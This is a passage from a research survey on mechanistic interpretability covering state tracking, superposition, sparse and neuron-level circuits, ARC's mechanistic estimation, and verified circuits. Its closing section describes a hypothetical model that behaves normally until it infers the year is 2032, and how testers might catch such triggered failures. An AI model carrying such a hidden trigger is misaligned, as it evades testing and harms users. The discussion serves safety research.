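*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined existing language models on passages such as "Put the watch into Box 1. Remove the jar from Box 2." Each passage ended with a question about one box. Just before CodeLlama-13B answered, probes could detect whether an object mentioned in the passage was in the box asked about with nearly 90% accuracy, but could identify which box an object was in less than 30% of the time. The box's earlier contents also didn't appear in earlier layers than its final contents. The model apparently gathered the relevant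 sentences in parallel once it reached the question, rather than updating the boxes as it read.

It handled removal by marking the object as removed, regardless of which box was named. Tang and colleagues used this to predict mistakes. If the hat is in Box 3 and the passage says "Remove the hat from Box 0", the hat should stay in Box 3, but CodeLlama left it out in 84% of such cases, and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B did so in 49%. Erasing the mark at a single layer restored the hat to the answer in roughly 60% of the failures.

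This doesn't show that language models can't compose permutations, because the passages rarely require it. "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1" gives the apple's new location without any reference to earlier moves, but finding the apple after "Swap the contents of Box 0 and Box 1" requires knowing where it was before. Tang and colleagues think naming the objects is the main reason their findings differ from those of Li and colleagues.

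Language models can have trouble tracking swaps described in text. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026), a version of Google's Gemma 4 that had to answer immediately began to fail at three swaps, though it could still report the last swap. The researchers copied activations from around the last swap in one history into another. This moved the reported locations towards the other history in 28% to 59% of questions, compared with 13% to 39% for a control edit. This is some evidence that the model keeps a running state, but it doesn't show how the model computes it.

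When Gemma could reason in writing before answering, it reread the history and undid the effect of the copied activations in 38 of 39 cases. Of 13 models that could answer with or without written reasoning, 12 tracked longer histories with it, and the median improvement was 4.6-fold. Writing out each arrangement lets a model work step by step without a layer for every swap.

Tracking variables in code can also require combining permutations. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) rewrote permutation tasks as short programs that occasionally print a variable, and trained models to predict the next token. Some recurrent models learned the task, but transformers failed. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tested recent Gemini, Claude and GPT models on tasks of increasing difficulty. The models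 did well when each variable received a fixed value or a new one. When updates depended on earlier values, as in x = x + 5, they got worse as sequences grew longer. On the hardest problems, which involve swapping values between variables, accuracy fell to nearly zero.

That hardest class includes permutations of five objects. If a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track them over sequences of every length without writing out intermediate steps. Combining moves in pairs lets a model handle longer sequences, but it can't remove the limit.

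## Does superposition block the step from small networks to large ones?

Superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, probably doesn't stop researchers from finding mechanisms in a language model, but it makes guarantees about those mechanisms much harder to prove. Each small network in the earlier sections learned one task and had more dimensions than it needed, so researchers mostly avoided the problem when explaining them.

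### Five features in two dimensions

The standard picture of superposition also comes from toy models. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained networks to compress a list of n numbers into m numbers and then recover the original list. Each of the n numbers stands for a feature, such as whether a text mentions a particular person. It is zero with probability S, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network computes

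h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x holds the feature values, h is the compressed version and x′ is the reconstruction. Each column of W is the direction in which the network stores one feature. Multiplying h by Wᵀ measures how far h points in each direction, and b adds a constant to each result. Training reduces the squared errors, weighting errors on more important features more heavily.

Suppose a network has five features to represent in two dimensions. If the features are nearly always active, the network gives the two most important ones a dimension each and ignores the rest. If the features are equally important and each is active only 5% of the time, the network stores all five as directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

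Neighbouring directions are then 72 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.31, and the other pairs are 144 degrees apart, with a cosine of −0.81. If only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, the five readings are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU removes the negative readings. A negative bias can remove the two readings of 0.31. It also lowers the correct reading, but the network offsets this with slightly longer vectors.

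This fails when features 1 and 3 are active together. Each partly cancels the other, so both read only 0.19, while feature 2, which is absent, gets 0.31 from each of them and reads 0.62. Such collisions are rare if the features are sparse. Two or more features are active on about 2% of inputs when each is active 5% of the time, but on 81% of inputs when each is active half the time. In that second case, the network does better by storing fewer features.

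The non-linear step is essential. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives the example of two features stored in one dimension. As the features become rarer, a ReLU can recover both almost perfectly, while any linear method leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

Elhage and colleagues also found that networks can compute with features that share neurons. Computing an absolute value exactly takes two ReLU neurons per feature, as in the Pizza, so 20 features need 40 neurons. They gave a 40-neuron network 100 features, and when the features were sparse enough, it handled more features than it had neurons, with some error. In one arrangement, a neuron reads one feature with a weight of 2 and another with a weight of −½, then writes to their outputs with weights of ½ and 2, respectively. The first feature interferes heavily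 with the second, while the second interferes only slightly with the first. Another neuron suppresses the second output when the interference would cause the most error.

The researchers suggested from these results that real networks are noisy simulations of much larger ones in which every feature has its own neuron. They expected real networks to show superposition and to contain both clean and mixed neurons. They were much less sure about the pentagons and other neat shapes, which they thought might be specific to the toy model.

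### How well the predictions have held up

Language models seem to represent more features than they have dimensions. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) presents a toy model in which the squared overlap between feature directions is inversely proportional to the number of dimensions. Four families of open language models matched the toy model's predictions quantitatively. Random directions follow the same rule, so the match is evidence that features share dimensions, but it is little evidence of how a model arranges particular features.

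The arrangement differs from the original picture when features tend to occur together. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) trained the same kind of network on real text. The features were the presence or absence of each of 10,000 common words in a passage. Related words often ended up with similar directions, which makes their interference helpful. If "December" appears in a passage, "Christmas" is more likely to appear too, so some of the signal for one can count towards the other.

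Weight decay favours this solution because it needs smaller weights. The network's squared weights add up to about 10,000 if it stores 10,000 words separately and filters out the interference, but about 1,000 if it uses the correlations to project the words onto 1,000 dimensions. The months again formed a circle, which the pentagon picture doesn't explain. In a simpler test with 12 features whose correlations follow a circle, networks with fewer than six dimensions kept the circle, networks with six to ten put features in opposite pairs, and a network with twelve gave each feature its own dimension.

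The general claim has held up better than the geometry, as Elhage and colleagues expected, but it has less direct support than researchers often assume. Much of the interest in superposition came from polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, points out that such neurons don't establish superposition, which remains a hypothesis for large language models. For example, a network with two neurons can store two features along the diagonals between the neurons' axes. Both neurons then respond to both features, but the features are at right angles and don't interfere.

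The success of sparse autoencoders doesn't settle the question either, because, according to the same review, methods of this kind can find readable features even where there is no superposition. Shi and colleagues cite a finding that autoencoders whose directions stay close to their random starting values score nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests.

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, questions the theory's basic assumption that a feature is a direction and its strength is the distance along it. He trained a single vector that made a language model perform four different tasks when added to its activations at four different strengths. He also found pairs of vectors in which each vector produced its own task but the two together produced a third, unrelated one. These results show that the rest of the network can respond to a direction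 in ways that the toy model rules out, but they don't show that the model normally stores features this way, because he had to search for the vectors.

### Why the small networks avoid the problem

The modulus-113 network has 128-dimensional embeddings but needs only ten directions, and the part of its MLP's output outside those directions was mostly noise. In a language model, the part outside the directions for one task includes features the model needs for other tasks, so researchers can't treat it as noise. Those features also add a little to every measurement along the directions the researchers are studying.

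Of the verified networks, only the Max-of-K network came close to this situation. It copies 64 different numbers through 32-dimensional vectors, and the part of the proof that covers this copying is the one Gross and colleagues could not shorten. This is a small sample, but it suggests that crowding makes proofs harder to shorten even when the network has a single, simple task.

Superposition causes trouble when many small errors add up. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/64, or 0.016. If 400 other features are active at full strength, and their contributions to a reading are as likely to be positive as negative, they mostly cancel and leave an error of about 0.31, the same as between neighbours in the pentagon. If a proof has to allow for all 400 contributions having the same sign, the error is 6.25, over six times the signal. The errors in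 Gross and colleagues' proofs grew so quickly for the same reason.

In this example, the worst case stays below the signal only if fewer than 64 other features are active, and 64 is the square root of 4,096. Shi and colleagues report more generally that a single linear map can recover every combination of active features only if the number of dimensions grows almost with the square of the number of features active at once. A slower method, which searches for the sparsest set of features that fits the activations, can work with dimensions that grow roughly in proportion to the number of active features.

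The worst case matters in practice as well as in proofs, because someone may go looking for it. Elhage and colleagues searched for the most harmful changes to their toy networks' inputs, limiting each change to a tenth of the size of an average input. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable to these changes. An estimate of typical interference would not guarantee that a model is safe from an attacker who deliberately makes the errors add up.

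Interference also limits what researchers can conclude from explaining one prompt at a time. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) discuss connections that exist only because features share dimensions. Most features are inactive on a single prompt, so their connections can be left out. An explanation of the whole model has to separate useful connections from accidental ones for every pair of features. The three researchers consider this a central obstacle, and avoiding it was Anthropic's main reason for studying single prompts.

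### Storing is easier than computing

One reply is that networks may share dimensions much more when storing features than when computing with them. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 proof by Adler and Shavit about certain families of true-or-false tasks in which few inputs are active. The proof shows that a network with a fixed number of layers needs more width to be able to compute every task in such a family than a layer needs to store the answers.

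In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) applies similar reasoning to language models. In a transformer, every attention head and MLP adds its output to a running vector at each position, called the residual stream. Linsefors expects features to share dimensions in the residual stream, which has to carry information between all the layers, but not to share MLP neurons. If features overlapped in both places, the noise would be too great, and correcting it would probably use more of the network than the overlap saved.

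Linsefors also cites a test that used a method from the interpretability company Goodfire to split a model's weights into separate components. The test found fewer working components in the MLPs than there were neurons. If the MLPs were computing far more features than they had neurons, one would expect more components than neurons. The method might have missed some components, so the count is only suggestive.

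Most of the detailed explanations of small networks describe what neurons compute. If neurons in language models mostly do one thing each, similar explanations might work for them too, which would support the transfer argument.

### Training networks with few connections

Another reply is to train models whose features are less likely to overlap. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Such a model can't easily spread a concept over many neurons, because each neuron has so few connections.

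The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of neurons and channels that could still do it with everything else held at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Deleting only the circuit severely harmed the model's performance on that task.

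The quotation-mark circuit has 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The task uses nine of the main components' 41 connections to the rest of the model, so even here the parts are not completely separate.

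The result for a circuit that closes lists was more impressive, because the explanation predicted mistakes. The model determines whether a list is inside another list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realised that a very long inner list should dilute the average and make the model treat the list as if it were not nested. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is a rare case in which an explanation of one network correctly predicted how differently trained networks would fail.

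Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Some of the extra computing power is due to inefficient training and hardware that handles scattered weights badly, not to reduced superposition. On harder tasks, some concepts were still spread over several neurons that also had other functions, and Gao and colleagues suspect that a little superposition may be useful even to a sparse network.

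Gao and colleagues tried to get around the compute demands of sparse models by training one alongside an ordinary model, with learned maps between the activations of the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A similar change for a different task had a weaker effect. They describe these results as preliminary.

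A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models each had a recognisable role, which was not true of ordinary models. That contrast supports the method, but it also means that success on sparse networks is weak evidence of how easily anyone could explain an ordinary one.

### Are neurons cleaner than researchers thought?

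In 2026, several groups argued that ordinary models need less untangling than this. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a circuit made of MLP neurons can be as small as one made of sparse-autoencoder features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model matched a verb to its subject.

In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its early evidence for superposition. Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, OpenAI researchers found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model.

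These percentages depend heavily on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored, as Cammarata acknowledges. One neuron that responds to the *Titanic* also responds, more weakly, to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata thinks most apparent mixtures are like this, and that they form when a neuron starts with one pattern during training and then expands to related ones. For example, a neuron for the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

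Cammarata's experiments on image-recognition networks test the theory more directly. Superposition predicts that networks short of neurons will start to combine unrelated features. Cammarata trained networks over a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the smaller ones had broader concepts instead, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network had several for different types. This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons doesn't always produce arbitrary mixtures. But the toy model predicts mixtures only for sparse features, and a language model has to store many rare facts, so the result may not carry over to language models.

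The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives firmer measurements for a newer Qwen model. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero on each run raised the loss by only 2.9%. Using short written descriptions of neurons, another model could distinguish passages where a neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy, though this is a fairly easy comparison. In a harder test, the researchers switched off a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage. They also say that some neurons really are polysemantic.

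*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, tested whether the sparsity holds elsewhere. It measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep on each token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept rose about twentyfold. An explanation of how a larger model handles a single token therefore has to cover many more neurons, even though the model is sparser in relative terms.

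*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a project in Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked at what neurons contribute to the output instead of what makes them fire. Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. In Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron fires on two apparently unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and adds "John" in both cases.

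In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. Facts were spread over many neurons, though the neurons involved generally represented related concepts. The companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, uses selected neurons to detect harmful text. These neurons generally did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained for the purpose.

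### How much of the objection survives

The neuron findings and the evidence for crowding are compatible because they concern different parts of the model. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons, which all write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. Even if every neuron had only one function, their outputs would have to overlap, and later layers would have to read each neuron's signal through interference from the others. Linsefors expects this division, with clean neurons and a crowded residual stream.

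The objection is therefore a fairly weak reason to doubt that researchers can find small-network mechanisms in language models. Feucht and colleagues found the 28 neurons behind much of Llama's addition despite thousands of unrelated features. But their prompts were short and similar, so most of the unrelated features were probably inactive.

Most of the objection still applies to guarantees. Clean neurons would be better units for a proof, and a readable list of them might shorten it. But the proof would still have to bound the interference in the residual stream for every combination of active neurons, including rare ones. The 2026 studies measured only averages over ordinary text, where the small errors tend to cancel.

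Researchers could test this directly by training a small transformer on 50 modular-addition tasks, each with its own set of symbols. Each prompt would contain sums from a few randomly chosen tasks, and the network would have to produce all the answers from one vector at the end. If each task used ten directions, as the modulus-113 network does, a 128-dimensional vector would have room for only 12 tasks without overlap.

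The researchers could first check whether an explanation worked out for one task alone still predicts the network's answers when other tasks are present. They could then check whether each neuron still serves a single task, as Linsefors's argument implies. Finally, they could write a compact proof for one task and track how far the accuracy it guarantees falls below the measured accuracy as prompts include more tasks. If the measured accuracy stays high while the guarantee drops to zero, the obstacle is the worst-case bound rather than the explanation.

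Following Prieto and colleagues, the experiment could also vary which tasks occur together, since the network might separate the representations of tasks that often co-occur and let the others overlap. A control network with 500 or more dimensions would show whether a weaker guarantee comes from the overlap or from having 50 tasks to learn.

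## How large a network can be explained with guarantees today?

The largest trained network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 weights. Other researchers have proved statements about networks with up to 2.6 billion weights, but each statement covers a single part of the network, a narrow set of inputs, or both. The compact proofs for Max-of-K cover every input to an 8,320-weight network, but they give only a lower limit on its accuracy.

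### Two standards for a full explanation

In January 2026, ARC released AlgZoo, a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, as test cases for complete explanations. For ARC, explaining a network means producing a mechanistic estimate of its performance, one deduced from its weights. A crude estimate is easy to produce. Someone who hasn't looked at the weights can estimate that a network choosing among ten positions is right 10% of the time, so ARC uses two standards to judge how good an estimate is.

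One standard for a mechanistic estimate of a network's accuracy is that it should be at least as close as random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. If the true accuracy is p, estimating it by running the network on n random inputs has an average squared error of p(1 − p)/n. For a network that is right 95.3% of the time, 10,000 samples typically give an error of about 0.2 percentage points, so a mechanistic method must do at least as well with the computation those 10,000 runs would take. ARC's *Competing with sampling* introduces the matching sampling principle, the conjecture that such a method exists for any computing budget, provided it receives suitable advice about the network.

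The other standard, surprise accounting, is stricter. It measures surprise in bits, where one bit is the surprise of seeing a fair coin land heads. If someone expects a network to do no better than guess between two positions, each right answer is one bit of surprise, and a thousand right answers in a row are a thousand bits. A good explanation removes most of this surprise but adds some of its own, because it relies on facts about the weights that could have been different. The total is the surprise in the explanation plus the surprise that remains once the explanation is given.

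ARC considers a network fully understood if this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimization used to select its weights, so that the explanation relies on no more coincidence than training had to produce. For example, if only one in a trillion random settings of the weights worked as well as the trained ones, selecting them would take about 40 bits.

### Ten weights

The networks that ARC has studied longest read a sequence of numbers, drawn at random from a bell curve around zero, and must give the position of the second-largest. They are recurrent networks, which update a short list of values, h, after each input x:

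h ← ReLU(W₁h + W₂x)

After the last input, the network multiplies h by a third table of weights to get one logit for each position.

The smallest of these networks has two neurons and takes two numbers, so the second-largest is the smaller one. ARC's analysis led to a hand-built version that is always right. At each step, the first neuron adds the new input and the second subtracts it. Each neuron also adds the other's previous value and subtracts its own. If the inputs are 3 and then 5, the neurons first hold 3 and 0, then ReLU(−3 + 0 + 5) = 2 and ReLU(3 − 0 − 5) = 0. The logit for the first position is the first neuron minus the second, which is 2, and the logit for the second position is −2. The network outputs the first position, which holds the 3.

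The trained network does nearly the same thing with less tidy weights. The difference between its two logits always has the form

a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

where a₀ and a₁ are positive. Their values depend on which of six wedges of the plane contains the pair of inputs. In four of the wedges, the network is always right. The other two contain the line where the inputs are equal, and there the network is perfect only if a₀ equals a₁. The two values actually differ by about one part in 2,048, so the network gets a thin sliver of the plane next to the line wrong.

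The pair of inputs is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the error rate is the sliver's share of a full circle. That share is 1/(2π × 2,048), or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. ARC calculated the share in a handful of operations, while sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

The surprise comes to about 40 bits. Checking the signs of all ten weights, and whether four of them are larger or smaller than 1, accounts for 14 bits. Checking which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in the four safe wedges adds 4 bits. The near-equality in the other two wedges adds 11 bits per wedge, and almost no surprise remains. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the optimization that went into the network, since training probably had to push a₀ and a₁ together.

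### From 32 weights to 432

Checking the wedges one by one is close to brute force, and it stops working as sequences get longer. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so the total surprise of the checks, in bits, would soon exceed the size of the weights.

The next network has four neurons, reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries among its 32 weights to avoid checking every region separately. The resulting estimates roughly match those from sampling, and ARC thinks it more or less fully understands the network, though it is less sure of this than it was for the ten-weight network. ARC also used the analysis to build by hand a version that is right 99.99% of the time.

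The 432-weight network has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out roughly what five of its neurons do. Neurons 2 and 4 keep track of the largest number so far. At each step, neuron 2 takes the sum of the two neurons' previous values, and neuron 4 takes the amount by which the new number exceeds that sum, or zero if it doesn't. The other three neurons build on these two:

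| Neuron | Approximate value | After reading 3, 7, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Largest number before the latest one | 7 |
| 4 | Amount by which the latest number beats all earlier ones | 0 |
| 7 | Largest number so far, minus the latest | 2 |
| 6 | Largest number if the second-latest is left out, minus the latest | 0 |
| 1 | Largest number if the third-latest is left out, minus the latest | 2 |

Neurons 6 and 1 suggest how the network could find the second-largest number. The maximum changes only when the largest number is left out, and it then drops to the second-largest. ARC built a network by hand that calculates the maximum with each of the ten numbers left out in turn, and it is right 99% of the time. But it needs 22 neurons, six more than the trained network has.

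This account is informative, but it fails both of ARC's standards because nobody can use it to calculate the network's accuracy. Most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections and no known role. ARC also couldn't match most of the trained neurons to neurons in the hand-built network. The descriptions in the table are approximations, and their errors are more significant for more complicated neurons. Someone who knew only these descriptions couldn't tell whether the network is right 95% of the time or 80%.

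ARC has challenged other researchers to estimate this network's accuracy as well as sampling does. One run takes about 2,900 multiplications, so a method that uses 29 million, enough for about 10,000 runs, should typically get within 0.2 percentage points of the true accuracy. Because a single estimate could be close by luck, ARC suggests adding random noise to the weights and averaging the squared error over many noisy copies. ARC would consider success a major research breakthrough. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC reports beating sampling on wide networks with random weights, but those networks were untrained.

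Nobody appears to have met the challenge yet. Keane, who tried it in the LessWrong comments, found that the network makes no mistakes when all the inputs except the two largest are zero, so its errors must come from interference by the other eight. Keane also sorted the neurons by their apparent roles and tracked which ones are active after a large input. This reduces much of the calculation to ordinary matrix multiplication. But much of this account comes from watching the network run, whereas a mechanistic estimate would have to deduce the same patterns from the weights.

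### Proving that a circuit matches the network

Verification software calculates limits that the network's values can't exceed for any input in a given region. Unlike ARC's estimates, these limits are guaranteed, but they may be loose.

Hadad and colleagues searched for circuits in small image-recognition networks by joining each candidate to the full network so that both received the same image. Software then had to prove that their outputs stay within a fixed tolerance of each other for every image in a small region around the original. All the circuits found by requiring this proof at every step of the search stayed within the tolerance throughout the region. Only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits chosen by testing on sampled images did so, depending on the dataset. The proven circuits were only slightly larger, but finding one took 3 to 50 minutes on average, instead of less than a second.

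The results also show a weakness in ordinary ablations. When the researchers chose circuits by setting the parts outside them to zero or an average, only 33% to 63% of these circuits still matched the network across the full range of values the outside parts could take.

It is hard to guarantee that a circuit is as small as possible, because a circuit can contain unnecessary parts even when removing any single part breaks it. Suppose three parts output A, B and B, and the network combines them with XOR, so that the two B's cancel and the result is A. Removing any one part breaks the circuit, but removing both B's leaves a circuit that works. Hadad and colleagues proved that a simple search avoids this problem if adding parts to a circuit that matches the network never stops it from matching. They also gave conditions under which this property holds.

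Even for a minimal circuit, a proof shows only that the parts are sufficient to reproduce the output near certain images, not what the parts do. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) tried to prove what they do as well, by comparing circuits with short programs that describe the task. The method worked on circuits taken directly from a trained transformer with about 8,000 weights. One circuit chose the closing quotation mark and another the closing bracket, and each proof covered all 128 inputs for its task.

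The same approach failed on a transformer the size of GPT-2 small. Somani repeatedly found bracket circuits that were perfect on the prompts used to select them, then tested them on fresh prompts. The first got 247 of 256 right and the second 255 of 256. The third got all 512 right, but only because it kept all 144 of the model's attention heads, so it did little to show which heads matter.

Somani then built a circuit that the software could handle. The transformer already used simplified attention and neurons, and extra training removed the hard-to-verify steps that rescale its activations. Somani replaced two attention heads with short programs that determine which tokens to attend to, and adjusted only the weights that read out the programs' results. The final quotation-mark circuit needs only one of the programs. It has three connections, from the embedding to the first MLP, from the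 first MLP to the program, and from the program to the logits.

For 1,280 listed prompts, Somani proved that this circuit picks the right quotation mark, ignores irrelevant content and needs all three connections. The proof also covers small changes to the final vector. Let u and v be the output weights for the right and wrong marks. If each entry of the vector changes by at most ε, the right mark's lead shrinks by at most

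ε · Σ |uᵢ − vᵢ|

The answer can't change as long as the lead is larger than this, and every prompt passes for ε = 0.01.

The proof's main benefit is the guarantee about continuous changes, since running the circuit on the 1,280 prompts would have been enough to check its answers. Somani also reports an input outside the list on which the circuit fails. More importantly, the full model still gets 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts right with both programs removed, using a route that existed before Somani changed anything. The proof therefore shows that a purpose-built circuit can do the task, but it doesn't explain how the original model does it. There is also no standard answer to compare such circuits with. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, know of no established way to obtain provably correct circuits for real transformers.

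### Proving that an interpretation survives small changes

Researchers often base their description of what an attention head does on a limited number of prompts. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to prove that the token a head attends to most stays the same when the embeddings change slightly.

The method uses the fact that attention weights add up to 1. Suppose the software can show only that the weights on three tokens lie between 0.5 and 0.7, between 0.3 and 0.5, and between 0.2 and 0.4. Taken separately, these ranges allow the first two tokens to tie at 0.5. But if the first weight is at least 0.5 and the third is at least 0.2, at most 0.3 is left for the second, so the first token always has the largest weight. The method therefore excludes combinations of worst cases that can't occur together. Allowing such combinations was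 also a major source of slack in the Max-of-K proofs.

Zhang and colleagues applied this method to heads 0.1 and 0.10 in the first layer of GPT-2 small. Earlier researchers had labeled both as detectors of repeated tokens. On 60 prompts with a repeated name, they allowed every entry of the embeddings to change by up to 0.0005. They certified head 0.10 on all 60 prompts but head 0.1 on only one. Failing to certify a head doesn't prove that its target changes, because the limits may be too loose. In a broader test of this layer, though, the method certified 70% of cases, and deliberate attacks showed that no method could have certified more than 73%.

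The regions are so small that the guarantee for one prompt doesn't extend to any other sentence. Even changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, and the method couldn't certify either head on any prompt for changes as large as 0.002. Beyond the first layer, the results also depend on an error term that the researchers estimated from samples and multiplied by a safety factor, so they are not strictly proofs.

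In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) studied larger regions that reflect changes in wording. They examined sparse autoencoders and other replacement networks, which are trained to imitate part of a language model and are easier to read. People who interpret language models often read features from these networks instead of the model itself, so it matters how closely the two agree.

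For each test sentence, Ladner and Althoff swapped in synonyms, recorded the activations at one layer for every version, and found the smallest box that contained them all. They then used verification software to find a bound, δ, and prove that at every point in the box, each entry of the replacement network's output is within δ of the value it should reproduce.

In layer 1 of GPT-2, the certified gap for the sparse autoencoder was typically below 1, but changing the wording alone can move the model's own activations by about as much. Both the certified gap and the lower limits found by deliberate attacks grew in later layers, so the increase wasn't just a result of loose proofs.

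Retraining the sparse autoencoder at layer 6 on whole boxes instead of single points cut the certified gap by about 90%, to a median of around 50. That is still very large compared with the boxes, which typically extend less than 1 from their centre in any dimension. Retraining also made the network less accurate on unaltered sentences, and it raised the median gap for a very small box of radius 0.01 from about 11 to 30.

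An interpretation usually depends on the most active features. Ladner and Althoff count one of the top 20 features as provably retained if fewer than 20 others could overtake it anywhere in the box. Only 2 or 3 of the top 20 met this test at layer 6, even after retraining. Others may also stay in the top 20, but the method can't guarantee it. Before retraining, attacks found points where more than half of the top 20 changed in GPT-2's worst layer, even though the box allowed for only one synonym.

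The usual effect of a synonym on the interpretation may be smaller than this, because the box combines the extreme values from different versions of a sentence, and most points in it correspond to no sentence. GPT-2's own next-token prediction also changed in 21% of the single-synonym paraphrases, and a faithful replacement network's features should sometimes change when the model's computation changes.

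### Larger networks, smaller claims

The claims get narrower as the networks get larger:

| Network | What the researchers established | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|
| 10 weights (ARC) | The network's error rate, about 1 in 13,000 | All pairs of numbers |
| 8,320 weights (Gross and colleagues) | Average accuracy of at least 95% | All 16.8 million sequences |
| GPT-2 size, modified (Somani) | A purpose-built circuit chooses the right quotation mark | 1,280 prompts |
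| GPT-2 small, 124 million weights (Zhang and colleagues) | A head's main target stays the same | Tiny regions around 60 prompts |
| Gemma 2 2B, 2.6 billion weights (Ladner and Althoff) | A limit on the gap between one layer and its replacement network | Boxes around test sentences |

The number of weights matters less than how regular the network's mechanism is and how much of its behaviour the claim has to cover. Ladner and Althoff could check one layer for one sentence in about 1.4 minutes on a laptop, while ARC still cannot explain a 432-weight network. The Max-of-K networks have about twenty times as many weights as that one, but a simple rule describes nearly everything they do.

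Ladner and Althoff propose joining local guarantees by verifying each block of a language model separately, then checking that every possible output of one block fits inside the box verified for the next. At layer 6 of GPT-2, their boxes are about five times too small for this. Enlarging a box loosens the limits on that block's output, which may then require a larger box for the next block, so the errors can build up. Even if every check passed, this would guarantee only that the replacement networks stay close to the model near a given sentence. Someone would still have to work out what the replacement networks' features compute together.

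## Which results on small networks would be progress toward guarantees for frontier models?

A result on a small network is progress toward guarantees for frontier models, the most capable models of their time, if its method could also work on networks that are larger, messier and trained on many things at once. The explanations of modular addition and group composition are only limited progress by this standard, because people had to work them out by hand, one task at a time. In 2026, ARC published a method that doesn't require this manual work and whose advantage over running the network grows as the network gets wider, though so far it works only on networks with random weights.

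### What a guarantee would have to state

For networks that find the largest of four numbers, Gross and colleagues' cubic program guaranteed an accuracy of about 95% on average. A guarantee for a frontier model would have to cover much rarer failures. A model that answers a billion requests a day would cause about one catastrophe a day even if only one answer in a billion were catastrophic.

Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, a talk about ARC's work, sets out what someone has to specify first: the inputs and how often each occurs (D), the model (M), and a rule C that returns 1 for a catastrophic output and 0 for any other. The guarantee would then be

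P[C(M(x)) = 1] ≤ δ, for x drawn from D

where δ is a very small number. To be 95% confident that the probability is below one in a billion, testers would need about three billion runs without a single catastrophe. Even then, the result would apply only to D.

Hilton's example is a model that behaves normally until it infers that the year is 2032. Testers could change the dates on news articles, but a capable model might detect that other details don't fit. Hilton suggests randomising details testers can't predict, such as the president's name, so that at least a few articles are convincing. The model would then misbehave on a tiny share of D. Testers probably wouldn't come across these inputs, but they could perhaps estimate the share from the model's internals.

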